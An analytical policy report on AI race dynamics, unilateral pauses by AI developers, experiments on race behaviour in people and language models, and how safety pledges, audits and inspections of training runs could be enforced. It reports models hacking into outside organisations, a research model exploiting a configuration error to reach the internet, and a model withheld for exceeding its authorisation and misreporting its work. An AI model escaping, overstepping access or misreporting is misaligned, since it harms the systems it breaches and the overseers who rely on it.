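Unlike compute floors, which fix the dates and leave the risk uncertain, a ceiling on risk leaves the dates uncertain. If a developer kept the main scenario's ceiling and safety research turned out half as productive as expected, it would fall 25 months behind its full-speed schedule, or 52 months if the research were a quarter as productive. A company with a rival one year behind could not keep to the ceiling in either case without losing its lead.

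Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for a developer to stay under the hazard ceiling and still meet the deadline. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. At the productivity assumed in the main scenario, a developer using all its compute for safety research would need 17.2 months to learn enough to close that gap. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as the main scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), or no plan can meet both limits.

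One plan works at 69%. The developer spends a year using all its compute for safety, then follows its original research path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the same research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This leaves a risk of 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months, and a single company would go bankrupt long before then. A regulator might still accept such a gap for a whole industry.

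If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, customers can lose less while the risk is still about 8%. The developer learns for 7.5 months and then serves customers with about 39% of its compute. Customers lose 4% of what the services would have been worth to them over five years.

An American company's nearest rivals are other American companies, only weeks behind. If all three firms in the scenario paused for a month at the start of takeoff and put the freed compute into safety, the risk would fall by six or seven percentage points, compared with about two if only one firm did so.

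A company also can't wait until the danger is obvious to pause. In an 18-month takeoff, pausing after about month 16 or 17 makes matters worse even if all the freed compute goes to safety, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

A developer that can't accept any delay could take compute from customers instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this can reduce the risk from 75% to 51% without slowing capability research, if customers give up 11.5% of the value they would otherwise receive during takeoff. If only one of three equally dangerous firms did this and the others changed nothing, that firm would lose some sales but keep its full technical lead. The risk would fall to about 69%, nearly as low as if the firm had cut its capability research to 10% of compute.

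Sometimes, though, it is better to take compute from research than from customers. Gan cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to other uses, a small cut in research delays progress less, and the paper's calculations favour that cut.

### Which results hold up

The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff are judgments rather than measurements. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though for AI in general and not for a takeoff at full speed. Gan also assumed that racing firms put half their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so, rather than deriving it from evidence. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if companies moved that fast, but it can't show that competition explains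 how fast they really move.

No contest strength produces the assumed race if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or the risk is below about 12%. In a short takeoff, slowing down reduces risk less, because each extra month with a dangerous model adds more risk. If Gan keeps the original contest strength and shortens takeoff to a year or less, the firms race even harder and put 95% of their compute into research.

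Gan varied the inputs one at a time, including the length of takeoff, the growth of compute and the number of firms. When Gan removed the contest first, that step closed between 69% and 96% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, its share fell below half only when the risk at full speed was 25%. With takeoff set at 36 months, a common rule still cut the risk from 75% to 4%, but it lengthened takeoff to 84 months.

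The paper gives the effect of a single firm's slowdown only for the main scenario. The finding that one firm achieves much less than a common rule should hold more widely, because a firm responsible for a third of the danger can't remove the other two thirds itself. The exact fraction is less certain, since it depends on how rivals respond. In Gan's model, each firm chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't reward a rival's restraint by slowing down later, as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

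## How rivals respond to restraint

The effect of one developer's slowdown depends partly on whether its rivals slow down too, ignore it or use the time to get ahead. In Gan's model they slow a little, but only because Gan chose payoffs that make slowing worthwhile. Researchers have also tested how people and language models behave in a simplified AI race. In 2026, AI companies paused training or held back models several times.

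### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival chose.

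| Points for the player | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

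| Maximum risk | People analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round | Average score if both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Two players who always chose safe development would each score 59 in a nine-round race. Pairs in the 60% and 90% groups would therefore have done far better by both staying safe, yet people chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it wasn't. People who had picked riskier gambles in a separate task didn't make more unsafe choices either.

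The prize rules probably explain some of this. Against a rival who always chooses safe, a player who chooses unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes all 100 points. Over nine rounds, that one choice carries a risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group, and raises the player's expected score from 59 to 99.

The gap between the 10% group and the others is harder to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

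Players responded to each other's choices. In the fullest version of the main analysis, when a player was level with a rival and had just chosen safe, an unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to 65%. Restraint therefore seems to encourage some restraint, but many players took risks against a rival who had just been careful.

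Even this result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers searched for it after their registered predictions had failed. In the registered form of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, the multiple falls to 1.3. An association at least that strong would appear about 6% of the time if there were no real association.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although falling behind comes first in the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each full step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.3. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe, being behind made no clear difference.

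If both effects are real, they favour a leader who slows down. The rival sees a safe choice and is also less far behind, so it has two reasons to be more careful. But the leader may then fall behind and be tempted to take risks itself.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

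GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it didn't play like people. Pham and colleagues sorted every player's opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, each starting with a round in which both copies chose safe.

The AI models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted what people did next, with 48% of the total weight in a statistical model. It had 51% of the weight for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered much more. Claude Opus 5 mainly followed the stated risk, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

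Each model played against a copy of itself, so a cautious model rarely met a reckless one. The experiment therefore can't show how Claude Opus 5 would treat a rival that exploited its caution. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Among the models tested for this, describing the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

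Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may understand the game better, but Pham and colleagues did not run the full check on them.

They also rebuilt the theoretical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had used to explain the human results. In this model, successful strategies spread by imitation. At its main setting, it predicts 98% unsafe choices in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group, but the real figure was 56% in both. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer match only by assuming that people often behave almost at random.

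### From the game to real companies

The experiment with people shows that a race can lead ordinary people to take risks that leave both sides worse off, even when they don't particularly like risk. It can't show how strongly a company would react. The players had a few pounds at stake, answered to no board, investors or regulators, and couldn't talk to each other. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in a real AI race it could hurt the rival and everyone else, which gives a company more reason to care whether its rival slows down.

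Unlike AI companies, the players also saw every move their rival made. When an interviewer asked Altman on 18 November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called this a race "in the fog of war", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A company can't respond to restraint it can't see, so companies probably respond less to a rival's last move than the players did.

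### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. This was the longest restraint of 2026, and it began before any of the year's widely reported incidents. In October, Amodei wrote that it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI may well have gained, because it was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index by September. But it might have caught up anyway, and the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

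The summer's pauses were a response to security incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, for models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

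OpenAI's security work took people away from products. TheWrap reports that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security around August, while Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects.

Anthropic slowed some work at about the same time. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company had just learned that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which was reason enough to pause whatever its rival did. The timing therefore doesn't show that either was responding to the other's restraint.

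### The September pledges

A company can match a rival's words, its procedures or its speed, and each is harder to match than the one before. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but gave no details, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026). His company xAI, now SpaceXAI, therefore matched only Anthropic's words.

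Two days later, Altman went further, writing that progress should be slower than it could be and that competition between American companies didn't justify recklessness, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He also said that OpenAI wrote an explicit argument for safety before any reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed a slowdown provided a handful of organisations couldn't control it. Zuckerberg and Huang saw no need for a coordinated slowdown.

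On 16 November, about nine weeks after promising to use outside evaluators, OpenAI announced that METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, would be among those assessing its models' safety. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the same day, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only pressure on it. But OpenAI had made its promise within hours of Anthropic's, well before the lawsuit. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one company's voluntary step can lead a rival to promise the same.

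Limits on who can use a model's hacking capabilities have also spread. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fuller access to GPT-6 Astra than ordinary customers get, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* (2026). In November, Google said it would offer trusted defenders a cybersecurity version of its Gemini 4 Neon model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. These limits may have spread because they lose companies few sales, since most customers don't need a model that can break into computers, and because a company that sells one to criminals risks lawsuits.

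### OpenAI's second pause and the model it shelved

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and cut off the models' internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

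This pause also followed an incident, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI did not quantify how far the pause set it back against rivals.

The way OpenAI reported the pause also made it hard for others to match. OpenAI did not say until 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the previous three weeks, a rival willing to slow for as long as OpenAI did had no public way of knowing that the pause was over.

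OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to voluntary. It halted the release on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, much as Zuckerberg would predict.

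The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November. It was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI priced it 20% below GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Withholding one version therefore delayed OpenAI's next flagship by a few weeks at most, and the replacement was more capable.

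### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is a better test of how rivals respond to restraint, because by his account no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Anthropic will keep some newer models off general release until its filters against misuse improve.

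Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is also about twice OpenAI's three-week lead in September. But if Anthropic's researchers use the time before training starts to improve their data and methods, the training may go faster and make up some of the delay, or it may produce a better model.

The 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors will probably slow Anthropic down less. Its staff can still use the previous model for that work, so they only go without the new model's improvements for two weeks. The wait also doesn't apply to research on safety, security or alignment.

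Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The company had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it said it had recently put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products.

As Tech Trenches accepts, the prospectus makes the delay more believable because a company can face legal penalties for making false statements in a prospectus. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a first step towards common rules. Rivals had those five weeks to respond, but few people would have read a line about risk in a long prospectus as an invitation to slow down.

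### Did anyone match the speed?

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published its own call for shared limits and promised to release its perplexity figures. According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed the figures as a step towards a common measure of capability. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's words and perhaps its procedure, but by the start of December no rival had publicly responded to Anthropic's delay with a delay of its own.

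Other developers kept releasing models throughout the year's pauses. In August, Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*) and xAI released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi also released models in August and September (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8*; SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*).

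| Restraint | What others released in the same weeks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause, with its largest run on hold until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), a DeepSeek test model (21 August) |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 (September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (1 October) |
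| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, replaced on 17 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (October), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| Anthropic's training delay, from November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November), Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

Google is the clearest case of a company that kept releasing models. On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Less than two weeks later it introduced Argon, and by 18 November it had released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Neon replaced Argon, which had been on the market for only seven weeks. But the number of releases exaggerates the progress. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* placed the model third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Artificial Analysis called the improvement over Carbon small.

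The releases show that none of these companies delayed a finished product for a rival's sake, but they are not evidence that the companies exploited their rivals' pauses. A model released on 22 September was largely finished before OpenAI stopped training two days earlier. If a company changed its plans in September, the effect would appear mainly in the models it releases in 2027, and outsiders rarely know when those models were originally due.

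The year's pauses were also too short to have much visible effect. OpenAI's two lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of its training. The best public models kept improving through the autumn, and OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in late November. Any advantage a rival gained from OpenAI's pauses was therefore small or brief. Nobody has tried a pause long enough to give a competitor a lasting lead, the outcome that opponents of unilateral restraint fear.

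It is also impossible to separate a developer's response to its rivals from its response to events that affect them all. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all discovered in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and all faced more public scrutiny afterwards. They might all have become more careful even if none had paid attention to the others. The experiment with people has a milder form of this problem, since two players in the same race share a history that shapes both players' choices.

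A better test would be a long delay by one company, without a preceding incident and with rivals able to see when it began and ended. By Amodei's account, no incident preceded Anthropic's delay, but the delay was not long, and rivals could not see when it began and ended.

### Customers and investors

Customers had little to react to, because they can't see a training pause and could keep using OpenAI's existing models. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Its annual revenue rate was near $70 billion by late September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, compared with reports of just over $40 billion in mid-August. If those figures are right, the August pause didn't drive customers away, but the launch of GPT-6 Astra between those dates could have hidden some losses.

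Investors knew about Anthropic's six-week delay from the prospectus, but still bought $81 billion of shares when the company listed on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record. On the morning of 30 November, the shares rose by about 7%. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. They didn't treat six weeks as a serious loss, but they might react very differently to a delay of six months.

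OpenAI gave up more potential funding. On 12 September, Altman ruled out a public offering in 2026, saying the company had too much to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with industry and governments. Two months later, its closest rival raised $81 billion. OpenAI could still raise money from private investors, and by mid-November it was doing so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

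## Whether commitments and agreements can hold

Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay and its 14-day waiting period as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Calling them experiments is candid, but it gives rivals little to rely on, because a company deciding whether to slow down in return needs some reason to think the other's restraint will last once it becomes a disadvantage.

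### Why promises fail

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a sensible plan can fail even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this kind of plan time-inconsistent, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

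A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose a company promises to stop if a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, and the promise brings it staff and goodwill worth $2 billion. The company expects a 10% chance of having to stop, which would cost it $10 billion. The promise costs $1 billion on average, so it is worth making. But if that happens, the company already has the staff and goodwill, and stopping would still cost $10 billion. If breaking the promise would cost only $3 billion in lost trust, the company will break it. A company that planned to do so from the start would gain $1.7 billion on average, compared with $1 billion for one that planned to keep its promise, so outsiders can infer little about a company's intentions from the promise.

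Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise influences other people only if the person who makes it can't easily break it. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence, but once free he would have good reason to talk. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that talking would ruin him too. A company that wants its rivals to believe its promises can likewise gain from a heavy penalty for breaking them. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion.

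Four questions help to show whether a promise is likely to hold.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger measurable? | "If a model becomes too dangerous" | A stated result on a named test |
| Who judges it? | The company's executives | An outside body that rivals also trust |
| Can the company change it at will? | Yes, by publishing a new version | Only with an outsider's consent, or after long notice |
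| What does a breach cost? | Some bad publicity | More than the company gains from the breach |

A promise that is easy to keep, such as publishing a report, can hold even when the answers to most of these questions are weak, because the company has little to gain by breaking it. A promise to slow down needs much stronger answers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 2023 pledge

In its 2023 pledge to pause, Anthropic tried to set measurable triggers by defining capability levels, but tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached one. The pledge was weaker in other respects, because Anthropic judged its own models, could revise the policy, and risked only its reputation by breaking the pledge.

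Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. In 2023, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who thought otherwise hadn't read the policy. He now says he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

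Karnofsky denies that the policy was ever that kind of promise. He regarded it as a first version, and says he would never have agreed that only its details could change. His early writing on such policies had suggested escape clauses for a company whose rivals rushed ahead. He has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans as a result. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was consistent about this, but says other employees were not.

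The most useful evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy. He concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his part. He also says that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of the change.

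Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to revise its policy. But if its staff described the pledge as binding, outsiders can't be blamed for believing them. Anthropic also had an earlier warning. In 2022, some employees told people that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capability, and many of those people felt misled when it did.

The breach doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money, since investors bought $81 billion of its shares less than nine months later. It probably did more damage to the company's credibility. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's policies as statements of intent and objects when its employees say they are "committed" to anything. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurts the company.

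He does give the company credit for dropping the pledge openly instead of changing it just before a release. A better promise could require the company to announce any change, say, 90 days before acting on it, so that a rival that had slowed down in return would have time to respond.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as outside testing, cybersecurity and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of 16 companies had done what it promised. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

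The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its word, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and some of the 16 build few models of their own and have little to guard. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and included no system for checking whether companies kept them.

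At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a stronger promise. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping a model, so the missing frameworks are a poor sign for the harder part of the promise. A company can also meet that part by raising its own threshold instead of stopping a model.

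The frameworks that did appear are hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" to describe major steps like a pause.

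These scores measure the companies' written frameworks, and a company could behave better than its framework requires. Some of the gap may also reflect how young the field is. But much of the weakness is a choice, because Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54% just by matching the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion.

In a third assessment, which covers conduct as well as documents, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of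 Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave no company better than a D+ for preparing for threats to human existence, and six of the nine failed.

The Future of Life Institute, which produced the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its panel's grades involve more judgement than a count of published documents. The grades also rest on evidence collected up to 3 June, so they miss the summer's break-ins and the pauses that followed. Still, the index and the study of the twelve frameworks agree on the main weakness, which is that outsiders often can't tell who decides, by what measure, or which independent party will check.

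None of these studies covers a company at a point when keeping a promise to stop would have required a significant sacrifice. Anthropic dropped its pledge before reaching that point, so the record on such promises consists mostly of companies withdrawing them early.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

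- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord has one commitment that outsiders can sometimes check. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the owner of a hacked system may well notice. But the commitments include no level of danger at which a company must slow down or stop.

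Each company also has considerable control over who audits it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits while meeting very different standards, and a rival would learn little from either result. But the signatories agreed to meet to develop standards, which could eventually make the audits comparable.

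The Accord is weakest on the consequences of a breach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises it as corporate self-policing. A company that falsely claimed in public to have controls might face action for deceiving consumers or investors. That could deter an outright lie, but it wouldn't stop a company from announcing that it had changed its mind.

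The Accord still matters because of who signed it. Zuckerberg, who had rejected industry-wide coordination two weeks earlier, praised it as a significant step. These positions are consistent, since audits needn't slow Meta down. Gan's model likewise predicts some reduction in risk but no slower race. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. On 4 October, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force", due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

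### What state law makes enforceable

California's SB 53 already turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

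The law therefore lets a court fine a company for breaking a promise it has published. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion in November, or $1 million every six and a half minutes. If a delay would cost a company $1 billion in sales, the state would have to prove a thousand violations before the maximum fines matched that sum. A lawsuit would also bring publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which might worry it more than the fine.

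SB 53 also lets developers decide what they promise. A developer can make a major change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law gives lawyers a reason to prefer phrases like "may consider". The law took effect in January 2026 and didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge less than two months later. There is no evidence that the law caused this, and Karnofsky gives other reasons.

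New York's RAISE Act, which also covers safety frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework meeting set criteria. The EU can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, enough to matter when deciding whether to delay.

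### What evaluators can see

Any penalty depends on somebody noticing the breach, which is the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Employees of an AI company can often see training schedules, internal test results and discussions of problems long before the public sees a model. An evaluator with similar access could notice a company speeding up before it released anything, while an outside tester who receives only the finished model could not.

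Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research relied partly on evidence that the company redacted, so the evaluators have seen more than its rivals can. OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research as assessors only in mid-November, which left little time for results by the start of December.

Evaluators can report a breach but can't end it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outsiders should believe a company's account of its own controls only if it names the person who decides and includes a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They would accept an honest statement that nobody has tested the stop yet, but a company that says only that it has evaluators would not meet their standard.

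They also want companies to publish how long a model takes to build and to check. If a company finishes a model every 60 days and its evaluators need 90 days to examine one, the evaluators fall another 30 days behind with each model. Even generous access would then matter less and less.

### Finding a hidden training run

A company that wanted to cheat would try to train a model without telling its evaluators. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to use this. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep enough records to prove how those weights were trained, and inspectors would check a sample. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

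Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips to find a large training run. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips for forbidden work, a random check of 30 chips would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If it used only 1%, inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors have a full list of the company's chips and can recognise forbidden work.

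The first assumption fails if the company rents computers that aren't on the list. Evaluators could look for these by checking in its accounts whether payments for computing match the work it declares. The second assumption is harder to meet now that AI systems do much of the research. Chips running a thousand AI researchers look much like chips serving customers, so an inspector would have to know who was instructing the model as well as how busy the chips were.

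Unreleased models raise a similar problem. A company might finish a model, keep it off the market and use it to build the next one. Evaluators could catch this by testing every model on the company's internal systems and checking which ones its research staff and software agents had used. Companies can also disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, as Anthropic did in its first risk report. The AI policy researcher Charles Foster, whom Mowshowitz quotes, knew of no earlier case of a frontier developer doing so.

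Employees may be the best safeguard, because a large secret project needs many people to stay silent. SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers. But former employees can describe only what happened before they left, and a rival considering a slowdown needs current information. Fast detection is especially important because Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy does the most damage when companies only slightly prefer pacing.

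Rivals could rely on an evaluator's report that a company had stayed within an agreed limit, without seeing everything the evaluator saw. This would protect the company's trade secrets. But companies that agree on a limit and share evidence that they are keeping to it may have a legal problem.

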